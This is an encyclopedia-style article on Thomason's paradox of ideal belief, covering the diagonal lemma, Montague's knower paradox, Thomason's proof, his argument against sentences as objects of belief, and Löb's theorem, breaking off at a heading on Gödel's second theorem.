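# Thomason's paradox of ideal belief and believing one's own consistency

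## Belief as a property of sentences

Thomason's paradox of ideal belief is a theorem about believers who can reason about their own beliefs. The American philosopher Richmond Thomason proved it in 1980. Suppose a believer accepts elementary arithmetic, believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has each of the beliefs it has, and believes that its own beliefs are true. The theorem shows that this believer believes every sentence, including "0 = 1". The result counts as a paradox because the conditions seem reasonable, yet someone who believes everything has no view about anything. It is closely related to the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") and to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which set limits on what a formal system of arithmetic can prove.

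The proof is short, but it depends on exact readings of "believes", "arithmetic" and "its own beliefs".

### Belief as commitment

An agent ideally believes a sentence if what it already accepts commits it to that sentence, whether or not it has worked this out. Nobody actually believes everything that follows from their beliefs. In *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, Bolander (2003) distinguishes explicit from implicit knowledge using the example of a robot whose stored sentences include "the dotted block is on the black block" and "if one thing is on another, the second is not on the first". The robot does not store "the black block is not on the dotted block", but that sentence follows from the other two, and given suitable rules of inference Bolander counts it as implicit knowledge.

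The agent need not have sentences in its head. Bolander borrows the example of a thermostat, which we can describe as knowing that the heat must go on when the room gets cold, though nothing inside it states this. A theory of belief can therefore be our description of an agent from outside or the agent's own reasoning. Most of Bolander's results hold on either reading. In Thomason's theorem, the two readings are connected by the rule of necessitation, defined below, under which the agent believes whatever we can prove about it.

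### Operators and predicates

Let φ and ψ stand for any sentences, ¬ for "not", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if". There are two ways to write "the agent believes φ".

One way to express that a sentence is believed or necessary is to attach an operator to it. Halbach points out in *On the Benefits of a Reduction of Modal Predicates to Modal Operators* that operators behave like the negation sign, in that putting one in front of a formula produces another formula. The other way is to use a predicate, which ascribes a property to a thing and so needs a name for that thing. As Grim puts it in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, predicates take terms to sentences, while operators take sentences to sentences. In English, "Necessarily, 2 + 2 = 4" uses an operator, while "'2 + 2 = 4' is necessary" uses a predicate. In what follows, ⌜φ⌝ is a name for the sentence φ, and B⌜φ⌝ means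 that the agent believes φ.

The main reason to treat belief as a predicate applied to names of sentences is that a predicate can take a variable. "Bill knows everything Sue knows" becomes "for every x, if Sue knows x, then Bill knows x". An ordinary operator cannot express this, because it must be followed by a whole formula and x is not one. It cannot express "John believes that one of his beliefs is false" for the same reason. Bolander allows that a higher-order modal logic might avoid the problem, but he does not pursue the idea.

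A belief predicate also assumes less than a belief operator. Logicians usually interpret the operator using possible worlds, so that an agent believes φ if φ holds in every world the agent considers possible. On this account, an agent who believes a sentence also believes every logically equivalent one. A predicate by itself allows the agent's beliefs to be any collection of sentences. Each ideal must therefore be stated as a separate premise, which makes it easy to remove one and see what still follows. The drawback is that a predicate allows self-reference, though whether operators really avoid it is a question for later.

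### Arithmetic as a language about sentences

Gödel named sentences by giving each one a number. In the version that Bolander uses, every symbol has its own number, such as 3 for a left bracket, 5 for a right bracket and 9 for the negation sign. The code of a string of symbols is a product of prime powers, with the first symbol's number as the exponent of 2, the second's as the exponent of 3, the third's as the exponent of 5, and so on. A sentence that begins with a negation sign and a left bracket therefore has a code of the form 2⁹ × 3³ × …. Since a number factors into primes in only one way, we can recover the sentence from its code. The name ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for the code of φ.

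Statements about sentences thereby become statements about numbers, and the agent needs some arithmetic to reason about them. It needs very little. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and the successor Sx, the number after x. de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*, list its seven axioms:

1. Zero is not the successor of any number.
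2. Numbers with the same successor are the same.
3. Every number except zero is the successor of some number.
4. x + 0 = x
5. x + Sy = S(x + y)
6. x × 0 = 0
7. x × Sy = (x × y) + x

This is a weak theory by a mathematician's standards. Q proves 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 and every other particular case, but it does not prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers. The usual proof of that uses induction, which Peano arithmetic includes as a separate axiom for every formula of the language, giving it infinitely many axioms. Still, for every computable function or relation on the numbers, there is a formula with which Q proves the correct result in each particular case. Grammatical operations, such as negating a sentence or putting a name in place of a variable, are computable operations on codes, so Q can represent the grammar of its own language.

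Q has only seven axioms, so they can be joined with "and" into a single sentence. "The agent believes arithmetic" can then mean that the agent believes that sentence, from which all the theorems of Q follow by logic. With Peano arithmetic, it would have to mean that the agent has infinitely many beliefs.

### The diagonal lemma and the sentence λ

The diagonal lemma is the theorem that for any property a language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property. In symbols: for any formula γ(x) whose only free variable is x, there is a sentence β such that Q proves

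β ↔ γ(⌜β⌝).

The proof rests on one act of substitution. Take any formula with a gap, φ(x), and fill the gap with the formula's own name. The result, φ(⌜φ(x)⌝), is the diagonalisation of φ(x). Computing its code from the code of φ(x) is mechanical, so there is a formula D(x, y) with which Q can express "y is the code of the diagonalisation of the formula with code x". Now consider the formula

α(x): for every y, if D(x, y), then γ(y).

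The formula α also has a free variable, so we can diagonalise it. Let β be the result, α(⌜α⌝). The sentence β means "whatever is the code of the diagonalisation of α has the property γ", and the diagonalisation of α is β itself. Q proves D(⌜α⌝, ⌜β⌝) and proves that ⌜β⌝ is the only number y for which D(⌜α⌝, y) holds, so it proves that β is equivalent to γ(⌜β⌝).

The philosopher W. V. Quine showed how to do the same in English, using quotation marks in place of codes. Adapted to belief, his example becomes: "yields a sentence the agent does not believe when preceded by its own quotation" yields a sentence the agent does not believe when preceded by its own quotation. The whole sentence describes itself without using the phrase "this sentence".

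For the sentence λ, let γ(x) be ¬B(x). The lemma then gives a λ for which Q proves

λ ↔ ¬B⌜λ⌝.

So λ is true if and only if the agent does not believe it. The construction needs only a language with arithmetic and a predicate B. It works whatever the agent believes and however well it reasons.

A sensible agent can meet a sentence like λ without anyone intending a paradox. In Bolander's example, a robot wants to record that it knows nothing about a certain striped block, and it does so with the sentence "I know no sentence that mentions the striped block". That sentence itself mentions the striped block. If the robot knows the sentence, then the sentence is true, since nobody can know a falsehood. The robot then knows no sentence that mentions the block, including this one, which is a contradiction. A more careful definition of "about" repairs this case, but only after someone notices the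 problem. The lemma needs names for expressions and substitution, plus a little arithmetic to express them. Depriving the agent of these tools would also limit its use of language. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, argues that talk about substitution is an elementary part of using a language, as when someone remarks that they would have understood "John" but not "Mr. Smith".

### Principles for an ideal believer

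Five principles recur in the proofs. Ann is an ordinary person on a good day.

| Principle | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive closure | B⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜ψ⌝), and B⌜φ⌝ for every logical truth φ | Ann believes that the library shuts on Sundays and that today is Sunday, so she believes that it shuts today. |
| Positive introspection | B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜B⌜φ⌝⌝ | Ann believes that it is raining, and she believes that she believes it. |
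| Believed soundness | B⌜B⌜φ⌝ → φ⌝, for each sentence φ | Ann believes: "If I believe I locked the door, I locked it." |
| Believed consistency | B⌜¬B⌜0 = 1⌝⌝ | Ann believes that, for all her mistakes, she does not believe that 0 equals 1. |
| Necessitation | From a proof of φ in the theory of belief, infer B⌜φ⌝ | If a friend can prove that Ann's principles commit her to something, Ann believes that they do. |

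Believed consistency is believed soundness for the single sentence 0 = 1. Believed soundness gives Ann the belief "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The first axiom of Q rules out 0 = 1, so if Ann accepts Q and draws conclusions from her beliefs, she will believe "I do not believe 0 = 1".

Necessitation is a rule about proofs, and it only requires Ann to believe whatever can be proved from the theory of belief. It is much weaker than the conditional φ → B⌜φ⌝, which would make her believe every truth, including how many coins are in a stranger's pocket.

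Believed soundness needs the most care because it is easily confused with soundness. An agent's beliefs are sound if they are true, that is, if B⌜φ⌝ → φ holds for each φ. The agent believes that they are sound if it believes each of these conditionals, that is, if B⌜B⌜φ⌝ → φ⌝ holds for each φ. Neither implies the other. A cautious expert may doubt that her beliefs are all true even when they are, and someone whose beliefs are mostly false can be sure that they are all true. In Perlis's example, one person describes a sentence as another's belief, which "distinctly raises the possibility" that the sentence is false, although the believer regards it as true.

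An agent who believes φ and reasons logically also believes "if I believe φ, then φ", so believed soundness adds something only when the agent is undecided about φ or thinks φ is false. In those cases, it commits the agent in advance to φ being true if the agent turns out to believe it.

### The knower paradox and Montague's theorem

The work that led to Thomason's theorem began with a puzzle about knowledge. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week, on a day the pupils will not know beforehand. The pupils argue that the exam cannot be on the last day, so it cannot be on the day before either, and so on back through the week. The exam then surprises them on Wednesday. In "A Paradox Regained" (1960), David Kaplan and Richard Montague reformulated the puzzle as a variant of the liar paradox, as Lindstrom and Rabinowicz (1988) recount.

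Kaplan and Montague arrived at the knower paradox. In de Vos and colleagues' version, K stands for "A knows", where A is a particular person, and a sentence D is equivalent to K⌜¬D⌝, so D amounts to "A knows that this very sentence is false". Kaplan and Montague assumed that (1) if A knows ¬D, then ¬D is true; (2) A knows (1); and (3) if ¬D follows from (1) and A knows (1), then A knows ¬D.

The sentence D is equivalent to "A knows ¬D". Suppose D is true. Then A knows ¬D, so ¬D is true, which contradicts the supposition. This proves ¬D, assuming only that if A knows ¬D, then ¬D is true. A knows this assumption, so A knows ¬D. But then D is true as well, which is a contradiction.

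Montague generalised the result in 1963. His theorem concerns any predicate N, whether one reads it as "is necessary", "is knowable" or something else. Suppose a theory includes Q, proves N⌜φ⌝ → φ for every sentence φ, and proves N⌜φ⌝ whenever it proves φ. Then the theory is inconsistent. In other words, no consistent theory of this kind has a predicate that implies truth and applies to every theorem. With a sentence λ built from N in place of B, the proof takes five lines:

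1. λ ↔ ¬N⌜λ⌝ (diagonal lemma)
2. N⌜λ⌝ → λ (N implies truth)
3. ¬N⌜λ⌝ (from 1 and 2, since N⌜λ⌝ would give λ, and λ would give ¬N⌜λ⌝)
4. λ (from 1 and 3)
5. N⌜λ⌝ (from 4, since N applies to every theorem), which contradicts line 3.

This proof is a simplified version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives a longer one that, instead of using the rule behind line 5, assumes that the theorems of arithmetic are knowable, that the principle "what is knowable is true" is itself knowable, and that knowability is closed under deduction. The longer proof then repeats the steps that led to λ with a K in front of each. Montague's original argument used a more complicated self-referential sentence because he assumed slightly less about which sentences N applies to.

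In the 1930s Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent theory with this much arithmetic has a predicate T for which it proves T⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Montague's result is harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of truth, because its conditions are weaker and fit knowledge and necessity just as well. The usual conclusion, which Grim calls "the current wisdom" before attacking it, was that one should express such notions as operators rather than predicates.

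Belief seemed to be different. Line 2 holds only for a predicate that implies truth, and people often believe false things. If we put B back in place of N and drop line 2, λ no longer produces a contradiction. If the agent believes λ, then λ is false and the agent is mistaken. If the agent does not, then λ is true and the agent has missed a truth. Either would be a flaw in an ideal believer. But Thomason's proof requires only that the agent believe line 2, not that line 2 be true of the agent.

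## Thomason's theorem and its proof

Thomason (1980) proved his theorem in *A note on syntactical treatments of modality* using believed soundness and positive introspection instead of Montague's assumption that the predicate implies truth.

### The conditions

The language contains the symbols of arithmetic and the predicate B. Thomason's conditions on an agent, for all sentences φ and ψ of this language, are:

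1. B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜B⌜φ⌝⌝ (positive introspection)
2. B⌜B⌜φ⌝ → φ⌝ (believed soundness)
3. B⌜φ⌝, if φ is logically valid
4. B⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜ψ⌝)

Conditions 3 and 4 together make up deductive closure. The theorem is that an agent who meets all four conditions and believes Robinson arithmetic believes every sentence of the language.

A sentence is logically valid if it is true whatever its non-logical symbols mean. For example, "Either 0 = 1 or it is not the case that 0 = 1" is valid, but "It is not the case that 0 = 1" is true without being valid, because its truth depends on what "0" and "1" stand for. Condition 3 therefore gives the agent no arithmetic, so belief in Q must be assumed separately. In the proof, "Q" stands for the conjunction of the theory's seven axioms.

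None of the conditions requires the agent's beliefs to be true, or even consistent. Only condition 2 gives the agent an opinion about its own reliability.

### The proof

Let λ be the sentence from the diagonal lemma for which Q proves λ ↔ ¬B⌜λ⌝.

1. B⌜Q⌝ (assumption)
2. B⌜Q → (λ ↔ ¬B⌜λ⌝)⌝ (Q proves the equivalence, so this conditional is logically valid, and the agent believes every valid sentence)
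3. B⌜λ ↔ ¬B⌜λ⌝⌝ (closure, from 1 and 2)
4. B⌜B⌜λ⌝ → λ⌝ (believed soundness for λ)
5. B⌜¬B⌜λ⌝⌝ (closure, from 3 and 4)
6. B⌜λ⌝ (closure, from 3 and 5)
7. B⌜B⌜λ⌝⌝ (positive introspection, from 6)
8. B⌜φ⌝, for any sentence φ (closure, from 5 and 7)

Lines 5, 6 and 8 each compress a little propositional logic. Write p for B⌜λ⌝. At line 5 the agent already believes λ ↔ ¬p and p → λ. If p were true, λ would be true by the second of these, and then p would be false by the first. So p is false. The valid sentence behind this reasoning is

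(λ ↔ ¬p) → ((p → λ) → ¬p).

The agent believes it by condition 3. Applying condition 4 with line 3 gives belief in (p → λ) → ¬p, and applying it again with line 4 gives belief in ¬p. Line 6 follows in the same way from (λ ↔ ¬p) → (¬p → λ), and line 8 from ¬p → (p → φ), the classical principle that anything follows from a contradiction. Since φ can be any sentence, the agent believes both 0 = 1 and its negation.

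The full proof for a given φ uses four valid sentences and seven applications of condition 4. Five of those applications are enough to reach the contradictory pair in lines 5 and 7. An agent can therefore reach a contradiction by drawing a few particular, easy consequences of its beliefs, without believing every consequence.

The proof uses believed soundness and introspection once each, both for λ. An agent could not avoid the result by giving up believed soundness only for λ, because applying the diagonal lemma to "¬B(x) and 0 = 0" produces a different sentence for which the same proof works.

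The agent also does not need to believe that it is closed under deduction or that it is introspective. Conditions 1 and 4 only have to be true of it, so an agent that has never considered whether it is introspective, or that firmly denies it, still ends up believing everything. Löb's theorem, which starts from the agent's belief in its own soundness for a single chosen sentence, does require the agent to have such beliefs about itself.

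The proof uses arithmetic only for line 3. An agent who came to believe λ ↔ ¬B⌜λ⌝ in another way would not need Q. Bolander mentions formal languages that have a term for "this sentence". In one of them, by the logician Raymond Smullyan, a special term always denotes the formula it occurs in. An agent using such a language could accept the equivalence because it understood the term.

At line 6, the agent believes λ and also believes that it does not believe λ. Those two beliefs do not contradict each other, but the agent is wrong about itself. Because it does believe λ, λ is false, and so is "if I believe λ, then λ", the instance of believed soundness with which it began. By introspection, the agent then also believes that it believes λ, which contradicts its belief that it does not.

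### The argument as a train of thought

Ann finds a card with one sentence on it: "Ann does not believe the sentence on this card." Holliday and Pacuit discuss a similar sentence, "Ann does not believe this sentence is true", which they call the Buridan-Burge sentence. They find the same pattern of inference in the belief version of the knower paradox.

Ann accepts the conditions of the theorem as a description of herself, although the argument needs her to believe only that her beliefs are true. She thinks:

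"Suppose I believed the sentence on the card. My beliefs are true, so it would be true, and then I would not believe it. So I do not believe it. But that is the sentence on the card, so the sentence is true."

Ann has now accepted the sentence on the card. Because she is introspective, she notices that she believes it. But she has just concluded that she does not believe it, and she has not withdrawn that conclusion.

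From here she can reach any conclusion. She reasons that she believes the sentence on the card, so either she believes it or the Moon is made of cheese. But she also accepts that she does not believe it, so she concludes that the Moon is made of cheese.

A real person would give up some belief well before reaching the conclusion about cheese. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about a single body of beliefs and everything those beliefs commit the agent to. Ann can avoid the conclusion by giving up a belief, but her remaining beliefs will then either fail one of the conditions or no longer include arithmetic.

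Perlis thinks that leaving out time in this way is part of the problem. In his example, an agent has exactly two beliefs, A and B. If it comes to believe that it has only two beliefs, it then has three, and the new one is false. A belief that it has at least two beliefs would have been true. So some truths about an agent's beliefs become false when the agent comes to believe them. Perlis suspects that an agent's belief in its own soundness is risky because it is about all of the agent's beliefs, including those it is about to acquire. The comparison helps explain why Ann's reasoning feels like a process in which something changes, but it does not show a gap in the proof, whose eight lines all hold at the same time.

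### An inconsistent agent and a consistent theory

The theorem shows that the agent has contradictory beliefs, but the theory describing the agent may still be consistent. B⌜p⌝ and B⌜¬p⌝ can both be true, although p and ¬p cannot. Similarly, a biography can consistently report that someone believed both that the king was dead and that he was alive.

The assumptions of Thomason's theorem are consistent, because they are all true when B is interpreted as true of every sentence and the arithmetical symbols are interpreted in the usual way. Under this interpretation, the agent believes every sentence, so it believes Q and has all the beliefs that conditions 2 and 3 require. Conditions 1 and 4 are conditionals whose consequents say that the agent believes something, so they are true as well.

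Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, uses an interpretation of this kind for a different purpose, to show that adding some principles about an arithmetician's knowledge to Peano arithmetic does not make a certain sentence Ψ provable. Ψ is true of the natural numbers, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, so there is a structure other than the natural numbers that satisfies all the axioms and in which Ψ is false. Alexander keeps that structure and lets the knower know every sentence. The principles about knowledge all come out true and Ψ is still false, so Peano arithmetic with these principles cannot prove Ψ.

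The same method works for Thomason's conditions. Suppose that we, describing the agent, also accept Peano arithmetic. Any structure that satisfies Peano arithmetic still satisfies it after we add an agent who believes everything. Our theory therefore proves no purely arithmetical sentence that we could not already prove, even though we attribute to the agent the belief that 0 = 1.

Together, the theorem and this interpretation show that an agent that believes Q meets all four conditions if and only if it believes every sentence. An engineer therefore cannot satisfy the same specification with an agent that believes less.

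The describing theory becomes inconsistent as soon as we add that there is some particular sentence the agent does not believe. It does not matter which. "The agent does not believe 0 = 1" is enough, and so is "the agent does not believe that the Moon is made of cheese". Bolander's version of Thomason's theorem includes an assumption of this sort, namely that the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation:

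¬(B⌜φ⌝ ∧ B⌜¬φ⌝), where ∧ means "and".

Bolander's proof follows the one above as far as the contradictory pair, then stops because believing both B⌜λ⌝ and ¬B⌜λ⌝ violates the new assumption. He can therefore state the result as the inconsistency of a theory, without the step to an arbitrary φ. Both versions are correct, but they are easy to confuse. Thomason showed that a consistent believer of arithmetic cannot meet the four conditions, but someone who reads only Bolander's statement may think that Thomason refuted them outright.

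The difference matters less in practice than in logic for an agent that uses the describing theory as its own store of information. Consider a robot whose stored sentences have the form "I believe that the black block is on the floor". If its axioms include Thomason's conditions and belief in Q, the robot can derive both that it believes the black block is on the floor and that it believes the black block is not on the floor. Its store contains no formal contradiction. But if it decides what to do by checking whether it believes a given sentence, the answer will always be yes.

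Montague's theorem differs on this point. His conditions make the theory that describes the knower inconsistent without any further assumptions, so no knower meets them, not even one who "knows" everything. Such a knower would know that 0 = 1, and since whatever is known is true, 0 would equal 1.

The two proofs nevertheless share most of their steps. Bolander proves Montague's theorem in the longer way, going through the same reasoning once about the facts and once inside the agent's knowledge. Let K stand for "knows", and let λ now be equivalent to ¬K⌜λ⌝. The reasoning inside the agent's knowledge then gives lines 3 to 6 above, so the agent knows both ¬K⌜λ⌝ and λ. The reasoning about the facts shows that the agent does not know λ, which contradicts the result that it does. Montague's contradiction therefore arises in our description of the agent. Thomason has no assumption that would let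 him draw conclusions about the facts from the agent's beliefs, so he uses introspection instead, and the contradiction arises among the agent's beliefs.

All three results in the following table assume that the agent accepts arithmetic, is closed under deduction and believes in its own soundness. In the row for Montague, "believes" means "knows".

| Result | Further assumption | What follows |
|---|---|---|
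| Thomason | Positive introspection | The agent believes every sentence. The theory describing it is consistent. |
| Bolander's version of Thomason | Positive introspection, and the agent has no contradictory beliefs | The theory describing the agent is inconsistent. |
| Montague, as Bolander proves it | Whatever the agent knows is true | The theory describing the agent is inconsistent. |

Believed soundness is easy to overlook in Montague's theorem because many presentations don't list it as an assumption. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) points out that the knower paradox depends on the knower knowing its own truthfulness, whether we assume this outright or derive it by necessitation. Alexander calls mere belief in soundness "already deadly", since Thomason's theorem shows that an agent's belief in its own soundness leads to paradox whether or not the agent is sound.

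### Thomason's case against sentences as the objects of belief

Thomason, a philosopher of language as well as a logician, wanted the theorem for a dispute about what people believe when they believe something. Belief, hope, fear and the like are called propositional attitudes. One school holds that they relate a person to a sentence. *A sentential theory* (1992), which defends a view of this kind, mentions Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine among those who took this to be a quoted sentence, and Israel Scheffler and Donald Davidson among those who took it to be a particular utterance or inscription. Thomason's note cites Jerry Fodor's essay "Propositional attitudes" (1978), in which the sentences belong to an inner language of thought. The rival school holds that attitudes relate a person to a proposition, which is not made of words and can be expressed by different sentences.

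One attraction of treating the objects of belief as sentences is that ordinary logic then works without special restrictions. Perlis gives an example with telephone numbers. Suppose that John believes that Bill's number is 277-1265, and doesn't know that Kathy has the same number. If we write John's belief with an operator, "277-1265" is an ordinary term in our own sentence. The usual rule that equals may replace equals then lets us substitute "Kathy's number" and wrongly conclude that John believes that Bill's number is Kathy's, so we have to restrict the rule. If we write the belief with a predicate, the whole quoted sentence is a single name, with no term inside it for the rule to replace.

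Montague had already argued that, for necessity, this convenience is not worth what is lost. Alexander quotes him as saying in 1963 that treating necessity as a predicate of sentences means sacrificing "virtually all of modal logic". Philosophers could still defend treating belief as a predicate of sentences, because Montague's theorem does not apply to belief. Thomason's theorem removed that defence, at least for ideal belief. The corresponding principles for a belief operator are consistent in ordinary modal logic, so Thomason could blame the problem on treating belief as a predicate.

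Many people accepted this diagnosis. *A sentential theory* puts the paradoxes of Montague, Kaplan and Thomason first in its list of objections to treating belief as a predicate of sentences. Perlis reported in 1988 that the two theorems had turned research on the attitudes away from sentences and towards modal operators. Bolander wrote in 2003 that they were "without doubt" the reason researchers who build knowledge into machines still mostly used operators, even though predicates can express more.

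Thomason's diagnosis goes further than his theorem, which rules out only a combination of assumptions. A defender of sentences can keep them as the objects of belief and give up believed soundness or introspection instead. Perlis does roughly this, suggesting that an agent aware of the danger would be more careful in what it believes about its own beliefs as a whole, and would better deserve to be called an ideal reasoner as a result. He also denies that operators are safe once the language has comparable means of self-reference. Thomason's argument against sentences therefore also requires that a good theory of ideal belief should keep all four conditions and that propositions allow it to do so.

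### The companion paper on semantics and psychology

Someone might reply to Thomason that the objects of belief are representations in the mind, rather than public sentences or abstract propositions. He answered this in a second paper, "Some Limitations to the Psychological Orientation in Semantic Theory". He began it in about 1978, circulated it privately in 1979 and presented it as a talk at least three times, but did not publish it in a journal until 2011. Its summary in the *Index to Available Material*, a list of his papers, is that "cognitive constraints on semantic representation lead to the semantic paradoxes".

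Thomason criticises an approach that treats semantics, the study of meaning, as a part of psychology. On this approach, the meaning of an expression is a symbolic structure in the speaker's mind, and understanding a language is an idealised computation that pairs expressions with such structures. His argument has the following steps.

1. A competent speaker can identify the content of every sentence of their own language.
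2. The language has infinitely many sentences and the speaker is finite, so the relation between sentences and contents must be computable.
3. A psychologist constructs a theory of what the speaker believes, where believing is assenting to the content of a sentence.
4. This theory should satisfy certain natural assumptions about ideal belief, including that the speaker takes their own beliefs to be true.
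5. If the speaker also believes arithmetic, it follows from the theory that the speaker's beliefs are inconsistent.

The requirement that the relation be computable is what lets the earlier theorem apply. Suppose that the psychologist's theory has a predicate A(y), meaning that the speaker assents to the content y. This is a predicate of mental structures, and at first sight λ cannot be built from it, because λ concerns a sentence. But symbolic structures can have numerical codes just as sentences do, and arithmetic can represent every computable relation between numbers. So there is a formula C(x, y) with which Q proves, in each particular case, that y is the content of the sentence x. We can then define

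B(x): for some y, C(x, y) and A(y).

B is again a predicate of sentences, and B(x) means that the speaker assents to the content of x. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence equivalent to "the speaker does not assent to the content of this sentence", and if B satisfies the four conditions, the proof works as before. Replacing sentences with mental representations does not avoid the paradox, because anyone who can compute one from the other can reconstruct it.

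One might object that no psychologist would accept these conditions, because no actual speaker's beliefs are closed under deduction. The objection has less force here than it would against a theory of everyday opinion, because the psychological approach already idealises speakers. It assumes that they can understand infinitely many sentences, most of them too long to read in a lifetime. Its defenders could idealise understanding but not inference, but they would have to explain why the mind's computations on symbols justify only the first idealisation.

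A theorist who takes contents to be sets of possible worlds can resist the argument earlier, by denying that the relation between sentences and contents is computable. On that view, logically equivalent sentences have the same content, and no general method decides whether two sentences are logically equivalent. Speakers would therefore often be unable to tell whether two sentences they understand have the same content. This reply doesn't help Thomason's opponents, because they want contents that a mind can compute with. Bas van Fraassen, whom Alexander cites for a case against believed soundness, questioned Thomason's reason for counting computability among the natural assumptions.

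## Believing one's own consistency, Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

For every sentence φ, Thomason's believer believes that if it believes φ, then φ is true. A more cautious agent might believe only that it does not contradict itself, which is the single belief ¬B⌜0 = 1⌝. This belief is weaker, since an agent can be wrong about most things and still be consistent. Some agents can hold it and remain consistent, but others become inconsistent, depending on what else they believe about their own reasoning.

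Take Ann and her card again, with the sentence "Ann does not believe the sentence on this card". This time she assumes only that her beliefs are consistent. She thinks:

"Suppose I believed the sentence on the card. I would see what follows from it, so I would believe that I don't believe it. I would also notice that I do believe it, so I would have contradictory beliefs. But my beliefs are consistent, so I do not believe the sentence on the card. That is what the sentence says, so it is true."

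From here, the argument continues as before and ends just as badly. Earlier she went straight from "I believe it" to "it is true", but now she predicts that she would draw the consequence and notice the belief. This argument requires her to believe such things about herself, whereas Thomason's theorem only required them to be true.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem uses a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and no consistent theory of the relevant kind proves it. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. It seems that this could go either way, since the sentence is true if it is provable and false if it is not. Martin Löb answered the question in 1955 by proving a more general result, as Graham Priest explains in Inference (2021).

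Stated for belief, the theorem concerns an agent that believes Q and whose beliefs are closed under deduction and introspective. The agent must also believe both of these things about itself. That is, for all φ and ψ it believes

- B⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜ψ⌝) (belief in its own closure)
- B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜B⌜φ⌝⌝ (belief in its own introspection)

Löb's theorem is that if such an agent believes B⌜φ⌝ → φ for some sentence φ, then it believes φ.

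The proof uses a sentence κ equivalent to "if I believe this sentence, then φ", obtained by applying the diagonal lemma to the formula B(x) → φ. The agent believes every line in the middle column below.

| Line | The agent believes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | κ ↔ (B⌜κ⌝ → φ) | Q proves it |
| 2 | κ → (B⌜κ⌝ → φ) | from 1 |
| 3 | B⌜κ → (B⌜κ⌝ → φ)⌝ | from 2, since the agent is introspective |
| 4 | B⌜κ⌝ → B⌜B⌜κ⌝ → φ⌝ | from 3, since the agent **believes** that it is closed |
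| 5 | B⌜κ⌝ → (B⌜B⌜κ⌝⌝ → B⌜φ⌝) | from 4, since the agent **believes** that it is closed |
| 6 | B⌜κ⌝ → B⌜B⌜κ⌝⌝ | the agent **believes** that it is introspective |
| 7 | B⌜κ⌝ → B⌜φ⌝ | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | B⌜φ⌝ → φ | assumption |
| 9 | B⌜κ⌝ → φ | from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | κ | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | B⌜κ⌝ | from 10, since the agent is introspective |
| 12 | φ | from 9 and 11 |

*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives the same twelve-line proof for provability. It compares the proof with Curry's paradox, which "proves" that Santa Claus exists from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Löb's proof uses belief (or provability) in place of truth. Curry's argument can move freely between a sentence and the claim that it is true, but Löb's proof has to go from B⌜κ⌝ to B⌜φ⌝ and then use the assumption at line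 8 to get φ.

Raymond Smullyan turned these results into stories about reasoners, first in *Logicians who reason about themselves* (1986) and then in a book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided* (1987). A reasoner "of type 4" has closed and introspective beliefs and believes that it does, so it is Löb's agent without the arithmetic. In one puzzle, such a reasoner has rheumatism and is considering a visit to an island with mineral baths. His doctor tells him that if he believes the cure will work, it will. He trusts the doctor but has no reason to think that he will ever believe the cure will work. Every native of the island is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. One of them tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

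The traveller reasons that if he came to believe the native was a knight, he would believe what the native had told him. He would also be aware of believing that the native was a knight, and from these two beliefs he would come to believe that the cure works. According to the doctor, the cure would then work. So if he ever believes that the native is a knight, the cure will work. This is what the native said, so the native is a knight. The traveller now believes that the native is a knight, so he concludes that the cure will work.

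Nothing in this reasoning is evidence about mineral water. The traveller can avoid the conclusion by doubting that every native is a knight or a knave. An agent that believes arithmetic has no such option with κ, because the equivalence at line 1 follows from Q.

The converse of Löb's theorem holds by logic alone, so Löb's agent believes in its own soundness for exactly those sentences it already believes. Smullyan calls a reasoner with this property *modest*. The theorem also answers Henkin's question. If H is equivalent to B⌜H⌝, the agent believes B⌜H⌝ → H, and so by the theorem it believes H.

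If a theory of arithmetic is sound, then "if φ is provable, then φ" is true for every φ, and Priest thinks it is true by the meaning of "prove". He concludes that a good theory of arithmetic should prove all these conditionals, which requires some step in Löb's proof to fail. He favours logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything and one cannot always infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Some arithmetics based on such logics prove every arithmetical truth and all of these conditionals, without proving every sentence. They also prove some contradictions, so they don't help an agent who aims to be consistent.

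### Believed consistency

When φ is 0 = 1, an agent that believes ¬B⌜0 = 1⌝ also believes B⌜0 = 1⌝ → 0 = 1, because a conditional follows from the negation of its antecedent. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes 0 = 1. Since Q refutes 0 = 1, the agent believes every sentence. An agent that knows its beliefs are closed and introspective is therefore inconsistent if it believes in its own consistency.

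The same thing happens with any other sentence. Suppose the agent has no opinion on whether it is raining in Lima, and comes to believe that it does not believe it is raining there. By logic, it believes "if I believe that it is raining in Lima, then it is raining in Lima". By Löb's theorem, it then believes that it is raining in Lima. Being introspective, it also believes that it believes this, which contradicts its belief that it does not. Smullyan proves a version of this result that needs less self-knowledge. If a consistent reasoner is modest, and believes "if I believe p, then I believe q" whenever it believes p → q, then it cannot believe of any sentence that it doesn't believe it. An inconsistent agent believes everything, so believing that there is a sentence one doesn't believe amounts to believing that one is consistent.

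This may be the hardest consequence to accept, because being unable to say "I have no view on that" is a serious defect in a reasoner, even if declining to vouch for oneself seems modest.

### Gödel's second theorem

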